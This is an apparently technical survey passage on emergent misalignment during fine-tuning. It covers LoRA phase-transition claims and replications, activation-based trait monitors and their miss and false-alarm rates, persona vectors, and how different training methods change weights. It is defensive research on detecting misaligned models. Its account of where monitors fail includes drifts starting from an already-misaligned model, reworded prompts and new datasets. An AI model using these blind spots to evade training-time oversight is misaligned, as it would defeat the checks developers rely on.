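Changing the window length can distinguish the two. In this example, increasing k from 5 to 20 lowers R to −0.8, whereas a lasting right-angle turn at step t gives a value near zero with either window. The calculation is only approximate for the usual optimisers, which average recent gradients and so make the noise in neighbouring steps similar. A control run on good advice is also useful, because if its path turns at the same step, the turn isn't specific to misalignment.

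### The phase-transition claim

Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, reported that a turn of this kind coincides with the onset of misalignment. According to Truong, rank-1 adapters in models of several families and sizes learned the directions for misalignment over a narrow window of training steps. The change appeared in both the adapters' parameters and the models' answers. Turner and colleagues called it a phase transition, a term from physics for an abrupt change of state such as freezing.

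If this is right, researchers could use the weights to work out when to look for misalignment, with little compute. It would also suggest that training reaches a misaligned solution at a particular moment rather than gradually.

Theory gives some reason to expect the turn to come first. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of LoRA* (2025) analyses low-rank adapters in matrix factorisation, a much simpler problem than language modelling. When the adapter's weights start very small, training first rotates them into line with the direction the task requires while they remain small, and then they grow while staying aligned. The paper's upper bound on the growth time increases only logarithmically as the initial weights get smaller.

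In a language model, an adapter that has turned to its learned direction but is still small would have little effect on the answers. If its contribution then grew by 3% per step, it would take 78 steps to become ten times as large. The turn and the behaviour could therefore be causally linked even if they occur dozens of steps apart. The theory doesn't establish that this happens in transformers, but a test should allow for such a lag.

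### "An Emergent Mirage"

In a paper published in July 2026, Rao and colleagues tried to reproduce the transition and tested whether it also occurs in reverse. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, which they chose because earlier work had found it had the strongest effect. They also had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each of about 6,000 questions. In some runs they trained the model on harmful, then safe, then harmful data, and in others on safe, then harmful, then safe data, with about 700 steps per phase.

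They trained one setup with a single rank-1 adapter, α = 256 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and another with rank-32 adapters on all target modules, α = 64 and a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵. They saved the weights every five steps and scored 50 answers to each of the usual eight questions.

Both setups became misaligned when trained on the harmful advice. In the rank-1 run, the rotation measure spiked near step 200 of the first harmful phase, but Rao and colleagues found that this spike did not track the misalignment rate. It did not recur in the later phases, even when they misaligned the model again. Instead, the measure rose and fell in waves whether the model was becoming more or less aligned, and the waves grew larger with each phase. The pattern was similar for A and B and for both adapter setups. The researchers concluded that the rotation measure may add nothing to what the answers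 already show.

The rapid recovery and later resistance described earlier came from these runs. The misalignment rate dropped sharply after only five steps (40 examples) of safe training and stayed low through the second harmful phase. In the runs that started with safe data, the misalignment rate fluctuated more but was still fairly high.

The cause was largely the difference in answer length. When Rao and colleagues made each safe answer about as long as its harmful counterpart, they could misalign the realigned model. They saw similar trends with medical advice.

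According to the abstract, the rapid realignment "largely" disappeared after this correction. The detailed results show most clearly that the immunity disappeared. They still include some rapid realignment with matched lengths, so the evidence that recovery became much slower is weaker. Either way, the original 40-example figure doesn't measure how easily good advice reverses misalignment, because the data changed both the content and the length of the answers.

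### How much the failed replication shows

The replication weakens the claim that the rotation measure is a general detector of misalignment, because a useful detector should not produce waves of similar size in both directions of training. But the replication doesn't settle whether Turner and colleagues found a real transition in their own runs.

Rao and colleagues compare a rotation plot from the rank-1 run, which spikes at step 200, with a misalignment curve labelled as the rank-32 setup. This makes the comparison between weights and behaviour less direct than it should be. The setups differ in learning rate, scale and number of trainable weights, so there is no reason to expect changes to begin at the same step in both.

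The behavioural curve is also coarse. Rao and colleagues report scoring every 25th checkpoint. With checkpoints five steps apart, that would be once every 125 steps, which is too rarely to test whether a behaviour appeared within a narrow window. Even if they meant every 25 steps, the kind of lag that LoRA theory predicts could make the two curves look unrelated. A better test would measure the delay between the turn and the behaviour's onset across many seeds and check whether it is consistent.

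The spike's absence from later phases is also unsurprising. In the theory, the adapter turns early because it starts out small and has no settled direction. By the second phase, it is large and its direction is established. Continued training may move it quite differently, so these phases test whether a turn accompanies every change in alignment, which is a broader claim than the original.

The isolated gradient spike near step 200 occurred in the rank-32 setup, at about the same step as the turn in the rank-1 run. This could be a coincidence, or both runs may have reached the same stage of learning. If they used the same data order, both may instead have received an unusual batch. Reshuffling the data would help distinguish these explanations, since a spike caused by one batch should move with that batch.

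The original result came from several model families and sizes, while the replication used one model and mainly one dataset. But a warning signal is only useful if it works on data its inventors did not choose. For now, a turn in the adapter's path is a good reason to score more checkpoints around that step, but it does not replace scoring them.

### Are sharp onsets real transitions?

A smooth process can look sudden when researchers plot it as a probability. Suppose a model chooses between a good and a bad answer. The logit gap z is the logarithm of the odds of the bad one, so its probability is

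p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Suppose the gap grows by a steady 0.2 per step. It is ln(1/9) ≈ −2.2 at p = 10% and ln 9 ≈ +2.2 at p = 90%, so the rise from 10% to 90% takes 4.4/0.2 = 22 steps. In a run of 750 steps with a checkpoint every 25, this rise could fall entirely between two checkpoints and look like a jump, although the gap grew at the same rate throughout.

The same curve shows how much an onset date depends on the threshold. The probability takes 23 steps to rise from 1% to 50%. If it starts at 0.01%, it takes 35 steps to reach 10%, and for much of that time a sample of 400 answers would probably contain no bad ones.

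Longer answers make the change look later and sharper. Suppose a bad answer requires ten tokens, each with the probability p from the example. When p is 50%, the whole answer has a probability of only 0.1%. It reaches 10% about 18 steps after a single token does, then climbs to 90% in only 16 more steps. Real tokens are not independent like this, but the example shows why judged answers can lag behind a measure based on token probabilities. Rao and colleagues cite a related argument by Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) that abilities that seem to emerge abruptly in larger models improve smoothly, if quickly, on a continuous metric.

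Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026), in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, looked at sudden changes one gradient step at a time. They trained small models on ten sentences whose correct last word has a near-synonym. In one of them, a surgeon whose patient has died is consumed by "remorse", and the model has to learn to prefer this word to "guilt". They tracked the quantity

Φ = Σᵢ pᵢ(G²ᵢg − G²ᵢc),

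where pᵢ is the probability of token i, g is the correct word and c its competitor. G is the cosine between two tokens' embeddings, the vectors that represent them at the model's input. Φ is positive when the likely tokens are closer in meaning to the correct word than to the competitor.

During full fine-tuning of SmolLM-360M, Φ often jumped. For "longing", which competes with "yearning", it barely moved for several steps and then rose by 0.69 in one. To find out whether a sudden rearrangement of the embeddings was responsible, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni repeated the training with LoRA, which left the embeddings frozen. The results varied by model:

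| Model | Jumps with full fine-tuning | Jumps with LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-2-medium | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Several jumps also occurred with LoRA on Pythia-70M. The embeddings in these two models could not change, so they cannot have caused the jumps. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni conclude that the apparent transitions come entirely from the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities.

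The experiment does not fully support this conclusion. LoRA froze the embeddings but still trained the attention blocks, so those blocks could have changed abruptly. It is also hard to tell why the jumps disappeared in the other two models, because LoRA trained more slowly. In SmolLM-360M, "longing" did not overtake "yearning" within 50 LoRA steps.

At the "longing" jump, the correct word's probability reportedly rose from about 0.5 to 0.95 while the logit gap grew by only 0.009. That rise requires the log-odds to increase by ln 19 ≈ 2.9, so the softmax cannot have produced it from a 0.009 change. The plotted gap omits the lengths of the embeddings, which affect the real logits, and compares the correct word with only one competitor. A smooth curve for this gap therefore doesn't show that the model's actual logits changed smoothly.

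The learning-rate results are better evidence that how abruptly a behaviour appears can depend on how fast the model learns. With full fine-tuning, Φ for "purpose" rose gradually at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ but jumped at 3 × 10⁻⁵. The training loss did not show when the correct words moved ahead. With LoRA on SmolLM-360M, all ten rankings had settled by the seventh epoch (pass through the data), but the loss fell by another 8% to 12% over the next three epochs.

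Prakash and Dontabhaktuni limit their quantitative claims to near-synonyms. They tested ten hand-picked sentences on models of at most about a billion parameters, and none of the experiments involved misalignment. Their work shows that a jump in a plotted quantity is not enough to establish a transition, but it does not show that the transition in emergent misalignment is spurious.

A researcher who sees a sharp onset can check it in two ways. The first is to plot the log-odds of the behaviour instead of its rate. If the log-odds rise in a straight line through the onset, the model changed steadily and only the rate looked sudden. The preference margin works well here because it is already a difference of log-probabilities. The second is to repeat the run at half the learning rate, with checkpoints at every step around the onset. The 22-step rise in the logistic example would then take about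 44 steps. A change that still took only one or two steps would be much harder to explain as steady growth.

### Which traits appear first

"Misalignment" covers several behaviours, which don't necessarily appear together. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) tracked two of them in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: hallucination (made-up facts) and malice (an intention to harm or manipulate). They trained the model with LoRA on medical and mathematical data, each in normal, mildly bad and strongly bad versions. They saved a checkpoint every two steps, for 210 to 281 checkpoints per run, and had GPT-4.1 mini score each trait from 0 to 100.

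On the bad medical data, hallucination began to rise at step 2 and reached a peak of about 95. Malice appeared later and reached a peak of about 40. Park and colleagues put the lag at about 18 to 22 checkpoints, or 36 to 44 steps, and suggest using hallucination as an early warning. On mathematics, hallucination rose above 60 but malice stayed below 0.75%. The runs on clean data stayed near zero.

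The reported lag of 18 checkpoints is doubtful. Park and colleagues also report that malice began at steps 14 to 16 on the medical data, which is the seventh or eighth checkpoint, so hallucination cannot have started 18 checkpoints earlier. The lag must refer to something other than the two onsets. The peaks don't clearly support it either, since hallucination peaked between checkpoints 10 and 30 and malice between 15 and 40. The warning would have lasted at most about seven checkpoints, or 14 steps, if measured from onset to onset.

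It is also unclear how useful hallucination is as a warning of malice. Park and colleagues suggest that hallucination appears first because alignment training only suppresses a tendency the model already has, whereas malice requires overcoming deeper safety training. A simpler possibility is that a model trained on bad medical advice makes things up because it has begun to learn its task, which is to produce false statements. This explanation fits the mathematics runs, where hallucination rose but no malice followed. A monitor based on hallucination alone would have raised a false alarm in those runs.

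*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found a different order with other measures. It tested truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. On medical data, only seven of the twelve models became less truthful, and they tended to do so late, well after general misalignment appeared. The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, while the hallucination score measures how much it makes things up.

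The results on insecure code were mixed. The paper argues that truthfulness should degrade earlier than general alignment because it is closer to the training task. Truthfulness did degrade in more runs, 13 compared with 7, and it followed task progress more closely. But in the five runs where both declined, general alignment declined first in three, both declined at the same checkpoint in one, and truthfulness declined first in one. In that last run, one seed of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the model became less truthful after learning 5.9% of the task but showed no significant general misalignment until after step 36 of 40.

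## Detecting a behaviour from internal activations during training

Judged answers and preference margins both measure a model's output. Another option is to record the model's activations at each checkpoint and see whether they have moved in a direction associated with bad behaviour. Activations take less compute to collect than answers, and they may change sooner.

### Cost and early warning

Reading activations requires only one run of the model over each prompt, with no answer to generate or judge. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used both a behavioural test and an activation reading at every checkpoint. The behavioural test required 72 answers of up to 600 tokens and 144 calls to the judge, while the activation reading required 115 prompts.

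Judging checkpoints frequently can be enough, if resources allow it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found a safe checkpoint with at least 90% of the task learned in five of the seven insecure-code runs that became misaligned.

Much of the evidence that activations change before behaviour does comes from comparing models trained on different shares of harmful data, rather than following a single run. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples containing different proportions of bad code or bad health advice. It analysed the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks them down into many features. One feature, the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. It became substantially more active when 5% of the data was bad, but misaligned answers only appeared at 25% for health advice and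 75% for code. Because these are finished models, the result doesn't show that the feature becomes more active before misaligned answers appear within a run. The researchers also identified the feature using models they already knew were misaligned.

Within a training run, changes in a model's activations may precede changes in its output by only a short time. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) measured how fast the geometric shape of a model's activations changed during LoRA training. The shape changed fastest at the same time as the model's next-token probabilities did or, in several cases, slightly earlier.

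Activations can also show a change that a behavioural test misses. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* trained Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, on mixtures of good and harmful medical advice. With reasoning on, a model trained on 75% harmful advice behaved like one trained only on good advice, but its activations had moved 71% as far along a power-seeking direction as those of a model trained only on harmful advice. With reasoning off, the 75% model's answers to questions about self-interest were aligned 30 percentage points less often than the good-advice model's. The activations had correctly indicated a problem, but a second behavioural test with reasoning off would also have detected it.

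Parekh (2026) claims in *CANARY* that a model's activations reveal harmful medical advice in its training data when that advice makes up only 1% of the data, while its answers show no sign of it below 7.5%. The main tests used a model with half a billion parameters and checked its answers on only 30 prompts, so a model that gave harmful answers 3% of the time would give none in about 40% of such tests. The activation score also separated contaminated from clean models almost equally well at 1% and 20% contamination (effect sizes of 3.28 and 3.67). If the score measured harmful content, the effect should have been much larger at 20%.

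### How the trait-space monitor works

Nghiem and colleagues' monitor tracks seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that call for it and five that call for its opposite. One harmlessness prompt describes a safe assistant that refuses harmful requests, and its counterpart is an instruction to ignore safety and ethics.

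They combine each system prompt with the same 30 questions and run them through the base model. This gives 150 activations for the trait and 150 for its opposite, all from the last token before the model answers. If h̄⁺ and h̄⁻ are the two averages, the direction for trait t is

d_t = (h̄⁺ − h̄⁻)/‖h̄⁺ − h̄⁻‖.

Dividing by the denominator gives the direction a length of one. All seven directions come from the same layer. To choose the layer, the researchers add candidate directions to the activations at several layers and look for one where this strongly changes the answers but keeps them coherent.

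During training, they run 115 neutral prompts through the model every ten steps. These include requests to explain neural networks and questions about loneliness or music, but none mention the traits. Let h̄(k) be the average last-token activation at checkpoint k, with k = 0 for the base model. The model's drift is the change in this average, and its drift along trait t is

Δs_t(k) = (h̄(k) − h̄(0)) · d_t.

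The seven results form a drift vector, which summarises a change in several thousand numbers. Nghiem and colleagues divide it by the length of h̄(0) because typical activation lengths differ by a factor of about 80 between models.

The directions stay fixed, although training may rotate the model's own representation of a trait. In a related case, such rotation had little effect on detection. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained classifiers to recognise harmful requests from the activations of four base models, then applied them unchanged to models derived from these. The direction separating harmful from safe requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the classifiers' AUC (the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random safe one) changed by only −0.015 to +0.053 on an independent set of prompts.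 However, a usable direction may not measure exactly what its name suggests. The same classifiers flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

Finally, a regressor predicts the rate of misaligned answers from the drift vector. The main version is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Nghiem and colleagues fit one for each model, using runs whose answers they have already judged, and raise an alarm when the predicted rate exceeds 6%. The calibration data consists of insecure code, bad medical advice, a mostly harmless set with some answers to harmful requests, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

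Calibrating the monitor requires judging 11,232 answers per model (12 runs, 13 checkpoints per run and 72 answers per checkpoint). Judging 12 later runs directly would require the same number, so the monitor reduces judging only for someone who expects to fine-tune the same model more than 12 times after calibration.

### Accuracy on new datasets

Nghiem and colleagues tested the monitor on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using rank-16 adapters on the query and value matrices. They trained each model with three seeds on three datasets not used for calibration: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation and evil numbers. The 36 runs produced 468 checkpoints. They labelled a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned, and 217 checkpoints met this criterion.

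The monitor missed four dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised five false alarms on the 251 safe ones (2.0%), with an AUC of 0.989. But many of the safe checkpoints were easy to classify. Evil numbers, which supplied 156 of the 251, never pushed any model over 6% and barely changed the activations. All five false alarms came from the other 95, a rate of 5.3%.

The new datasets also partly resembled the calibration data, since subtle misinformation includes medical advice. When the researchers calibrated the monitor without any advice datasets, but with evil numbers and extreme sports added, it missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints in the advice runs. When they also removed extreme sports, it missed 68%. Qwen and Gemma then had no calibration checkpoints with a rate above 6%, and a random forest cannot predict a rate higher than any in its training data. A calibration set therefore needs some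 runs that become clearly misaligned, even if they cover a different topic.

Of the 36 runs, 24 became dangerous. The alarm came before the misalignment rate crossed 6% in four of them, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. The average lead was only 0.4 steps, but a short lead is expected because the regressor estimates the current misalignment rate, not a future one. It is also uncertain when a run crosses 6%, because each checkpoint has only 72 scored answers. Five must be misaligned to exceed 6%, and a model with a true rate of 10% would produce fewer than five about one time in seven. The results support using the monitor to decide which checkpoints to judge, but not to predict misalignment well in advance.

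### Persona vectors and other signals

Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors as another way to monitor a trait during training. To build one for "evil", Nghiem and colleagues had each model write 1,000 pairs of evil and helpful responses and kept the coherent pairs that clearly differed in the trait. They subtracted the average activation over the helpful responses from the average over the evil ones. At each checkpoint, they measured how far the model had moved along this vector and used a regressor to estimate the misalignment rate from that distance.

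They compared several signals in this way:

| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms on safe checkpoints | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Evil persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Seven directions of greatest drift | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Length of the activation drift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Size of the adapter's update, by layer | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
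| Size of the adapter's update, total | 50.2% | 16.7% | 0.760 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The persona vector caught nearly as many dangerous checkpoints as the seven traits, but produced 64 false alarms instead of five. With a random forest, its false-alarm rate fell to 8.4%, but it missed 14.7% of dangerous checkpoints. Drake and Eberstadt found that removing their evil vector from a misaligned model did not reduce the misalignment, which suggests one reason a single evil vector may not be enough.

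Training loss did poorly as a monitor, even though Zhang and colleagues found that it often tracks misalignment. They mostly compared models trained on the same data, whereas this monitor has to work on new datasets, where the same loss can accompany very different behaviour. The total size of the adapter's update has a similar weakness because it leaves out the direction of the change. Monitors built from the singular vectors of ΔW retain that direction.

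Detection accuracy depended on both the traits and the regressor. With the same type of regressor, seven unrelated traits such as humour and formality missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and random directions missed 43.9%. With a linear regressor, the seven alignment traits missed 16.6% and raised false alarms on 21.1%, while the seven directions of greatest drift missed slightly more but raised far fewer false alarms. Honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility alone produced the same four misses and five false alarms as all seven alignment traits, and honesty by itself missed only 2.8%.

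A persona vector may not measure the trait it is named after. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight persona vectors to compare two kinds of training data, "instructed-false" and "immersive-false", for each of seven false facts. Only the sycophancy vector distinguished them on every fact. The dishonesty vector did so on four and the manipulativeness vector on three, while the difference on the evil vector was reversed. The paper describes sycophancy as the hardest of these traits to interpret as a clear sign of misalignment.

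### Harmless drift and recalibration

Neither the direction nor the distance of a model's drift during training reliably shows whether it is becoming misaligned. In Llama and Gemma, harmless training on GSM8K and harmful training on bad medical advice produced drift along nearly the same axis, and only the distance differed. But two Llama runs that moved equally far along that axis gave 4.0% and 29.2% misaligned answers.

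Nghiem and colleagues used a matched control to test how much the seven-number profile helps. They trained each model on reckless advice about extreme sports and, separately, on safe answers to the same prompts. In Llama, the safe answers caused 72% as much drift as the reckless ones, but the misalignment rate predicted from the profile was only 21% as high. Across all four models, the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9% of safe ones. It was much less reliable on Qwen, where it missed four of eight dangerous checkpoints.

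Individual traits are harder to interpret without a control trained on good advice. In the *Calibrated Instrument* experiments, fine-tuning Qwen on good medical advice shifted its power-seeking reading, and replacing that advice with harmful advice added a further shift about half as large. On some traits, two runs with different seeds could also differ by about 20% of the full effect, while resampling the test prompts changed the result by only 1% to 3%. An error bar based only on the prompts would therefore be much too small.

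Drift built up over about 60 steps with LoRA, but with full fine-tuning it had plateaued by step 10, the first checkpoint after the start. The measurements therefore can't show how the drift developed before step 10 in full fine-tuning. Once it has plateaued, its size no longer indicates how far misalignment has progressed.

The direction of drift was still similar, and the LoRA-calibrated monitor ranked checkpoints well (AUC 0.931). At the 6% threshold, it raised no false alarms but missed 21.7% of the dangerous checkpoints. Lowering the threshold to 3.5% would have reduced the misses to 8.9%, but finding this threshold required the test labels.

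Other changes also upset the calibration:

- **A different model.** A random forest calibrated on the four smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of Qwen2.5 14B, but none of Phi-4's. Calibrating on Qwen 14B's own runs reduced its misses to 16.4%.
- **Reworded trait prompts.** Paraphrasing the system prompts raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 8.8%, while the AUC hardly changed.
- **Longer training.** In harmless runs of 626 steps, an alarm based only on distance along the main axis flagged about 69% of checkpoints. A new classifier that also used the step number flagged at most 2.8% for any model and missed no dangerous checkpoints in equally long harmful runs.
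- **A misaligned starting point.** When the model was already misaligned at step 0, the monitor never raised an alarm, and recalibration did not make it reliable. Drift only measures change since the start.

### What an alarm means when danger is rare

Dangerous checkpoints made up 46% of the main test, and 98% of the monitor's alarms were correct. In ordinary fine-tuning, they would presumably be much rarer. If π is the share of checkpoints that are dangerous, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

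π(1 − m)/[π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f].

Suppose 100 of 10,000 checkpoints are dangerous. At the measured error rates, the monitor would catch about 98 of them and flag about 197 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only a third of its alarms would be correct. The same calculation for other rates and signals gives:

| Share of checkpoints that are dangerous | Correct alarms, seven traits | Correct alarms, persona vector | Correct alarms, training loss |
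|---|---|---|---|
| 46% (the test) | 98% | 77% | 74% |
| 5% | 72% | 17% | 15% |
| 1% | 33% | 4% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The monitor could still save a lot of work when one checkpoint in 100 is dangerous. A researcher would judge about 295 checkpoints instead of 10,000 and miss about two dangerous ones. But an alarm alone would be a poor reason to stop a run.

The 33% share of correct alarms is uncertain because the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0.4% to 4.4%. The share would be 71% at the low end of that interval and 18% at the high end.

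When danger is rare, most runs are harmless from start to finish, so false alarms in those runs matter most. In the main test, only the 12 evil-numbers runs were harmless throughout. None set off an alarm, but that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 22% in such runs. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would require about 300 harmless runs without an alarm, and those runs would have to resemble the fine-tuning the monitor is meant for.

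## How LoRA, full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the weights

Fine-tuning changes a model's activations through the weight update, ΔW. The structure of this update differs between LoRA, full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, sometimes even when the resulting models do equally well on the training task. Much of the evidence on emergent misalignment comes from models trained with adapters, so it matters whether these differences affect behaviour.

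### Describing a weight update

The Frobenius norm measures the size of a weight update as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a two-by-two update with rows (0.31, 0.29) and (0.29, 0.31), the norm is 0.60. Dividing this by the norm of the base matrix gives the relative change.

The singular value decomposition describes what the update does to an input. The input (1, 1) produces (0.60, 0.60), which points the same way and is 0.60 times as long. The input (1, −1) produces (0.02, −0.02), which is 0.02 times as long. These two multipliers are the singular values. In general,

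ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where an input along the direction vᵢ produces an output along uᵢ, multiplied by the singular value σᵢ. The vectors uᵢ and vᵢ are the singular vectors, and the largest singular value comes first. In this example each uᵢ equals its vᵢ, but in most matrices they differ.

The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, so this update has rank 2, even though its second direction hardly matters. The stable rank takes strength into account:

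(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)/σ₁² = (0.36 + 0.0004)/0.36 ≈ 1.001.

Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping report in *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* that LoRA updates often have a much lower stable rank than the rank the researcher chose, so a rank-32 adapter may act mainly in a few directions.

The share of weights changed, and so whether an update is called sparse, depends on how large a change must be to count. In the example, all four weights changed by more than 0.10, two by more than 0.30 and none by more than 0.35.

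Sparsity and low rank are separate properties. In a 2×2 weight matrix, adding 0.3 to all four weights is a rank-1 update, even though it changes every weight. Adding 0.42 to only the two diagonal weights is an update of about the same size (measured by Frobenius norm), but it has rank 2.

### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the singular vectors of whole weight matrices before and after training. They found that LoRA adds strong new singular vectors that resemble none of the old ones, and named these intruder dimensions. If x₁, x₂, … are the base matrix's singular vectors, a singular vector y of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder when

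maxᵢ |cos(y, xᵢ)| < ε,

where ε is a chosen threshold.

This is impossible in the two-by-two example, because any direction in a plane has a cosine of at least 0.71 with one of two perpendicular axes. In 4,096 dimensions, the width of LLaMA2-7B, a vector can have a cosine of only 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016 with every axis.

Shuttleworth and colleagues looked for intruders among the ten strongest singular vectors of each matrix. In LLaMA2-7B, trained on code or mathematics, LoRA produced intruders at ranks up to at least 256. Full fine-tuning produced almost none, even with ε between 0.6 and 0.9, and a rank-2048 adapter trained on mathematics had none. But a high rank does not always prevent intruders. In experiments on RoBERTa, a smaller model, adapters of every rank had them when the researchers kept LoRA's scaling constant α at 8 instead of setting it to twice the rank.

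Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, offer an explanation based on how concentrated the update is. For each base matrix, they calculate how strong an update must be before a new singular vector stands out from the existing ones. An update of size S spread evenly over r directions has a largest singular value of S/√r. This is S at rank 1 and about S/45 at rank 2048, so the higher-rank update is much less likely to cross the threshold. Across 18 adapters, the predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one in 82% of layers. Xie and Alanwar found that full fine-tuning spreads its update so widely that it stays far below the threshold in every layer.

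To find out what intruders do, Shuttleworth and colleagues scaled down the strongest one in each matrix after training. With u, σ and v describing that intruder, the new matrix was

W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ.

Setting λ = 1 leaves the weights unchanged, and λ = 0 removes the intruder. Forgetting here means the rise in loss on text like the original training data. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics at rank 256, λ = 0.3 reduced forgetting by 33.3% and test accuracy by only 0.1%. In a RoBERTa model trained to recognise duplicate questions, λ = 0.7 reduced forgetting by 33.2% and left accuracy unchanged.

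As a control, the researchers scaled down ordinary singular vectors of similar strength, and forgetting increased. This is good evidence that intruders cause some of LoRA's forgetting and that the model can do the task without them at full strength. Intruders can't be the main cause of forgetting in general, since fully fine-tuned models usually forgot more and had no intruders. But when the researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each LoRA adapter into the weights before starting the next task, intruders accumulated and performance on the tasks fell faster than with full fine-tuning.

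The strongest new direction in an adapter may mostly damage old abilities, so it is a doubtful place to start looking for a new behaviour. However, none of these experiments measured misalignment, so they don't show whether intruder dimensions encode it.

### Does reinforcement learning change only a few weights?

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Their definition of reinforcement learning includes preference-training methods such as DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They found that reinforcement learning changed only about 5% to 30% of the weights, although all of them were free to change, while supervised fine-tuning changed 85% to 94%.

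The changes were spread across the layers, and nearly every matrix had a similar share of changed weights. The updates had over 99% of the maximum possible rank. This is not very surprising, because even a very weak direction counts towards the rank, and a large matrix with randomly scattered nonzero entries usually has full rank. Stable rank would be a better measure of how concentrated these updates are.

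Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Their appendix gives the results for smaller tolerances, and for some models the difference is large:

| Model after training | Changed by more than 0.00000001 | Changed by more than 0.000001 | Changed by more than 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B (KTO) | 28.2% | 26.9% | 4.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct (SimPO) | 40.6% | 39.7% | 10.9% |
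| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B (PPO) | 47.6% | 46.8% | 19.2% |
| Tulu 3 8B (DPO) | 24.0% | 23.9% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B (GRPO) | 31.9% | 31.9% | 31.5% |
| Mistral ORPO alpha (ORPO) | 49.6% | 49.5% | 46.8% |

The last model is outside the 5% to 30% range at every tolerance.

### Rounding hides small changes

All these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Around 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight that starts on one of these values must move by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. Mukherjee and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ in their own runs. The usual Adam optimiser moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so a weight near 0.02 would need about 120 steps in the same direction to change its stored value.

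The gaps between adjacent bfloat16 values are smaller for smaller weights. They fall below 0.00001 only for weights under about 0.002, so the jump between the last two columns of the table comes entirely from changes to very small weights. A fixed tolerance excludes these changes even when they are large relative to the weight. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) instead used a test designed for bfloat16's uneven spacing. By that test, reinforcement learning changed between 8% and 64% of the weights, and supervised fine-tuning between 81% and 99%. Reinforcement learning still changed fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning, but its share can exceed the 5% to 30% range.

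Training programs often keep a 32-bit copy of the weights, update that copy, and round it to a less precise format to run the model. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) measured changes in both copies during reinforcement learning on Qwen3-30B-A3B. A single update changed over 99% of the 32-bit weights. After rounding to a 16-bit format slightly more precise than bfloat16, only 2.4% of the weights had changed, and after rounding to an 8-bit format, only 0.07% had. Most of the sparsity therefore comes from rounding rather than from the update itself.

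Reinforcement learning may look sparser than supervised fine-tuning because it usually needs low learning rates to remain stable, and low rates produce many weight changes too small for bfloat16 to store. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that bfloat16 erases a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight, and that the learning rate is the main factor in how many changes are kept. At about 3 × 10⁻⁶, most single-step updates are erased. In the paper's runs, rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶ destabilised training.

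Mukherjee and colleagues emphasise the training data instead. When a model learns from answers it was already likely to give, the gradients change the weights little. Supervised training on a model's own successful answers changed about 9% of the weights, whereas DPO on unfamiliar answers changed about 93%. So an update can be sparse without reinforcement learning. But several of these comparisons use published models trained with different settings, and they don't separate the effect of the data from that of the learning rate.

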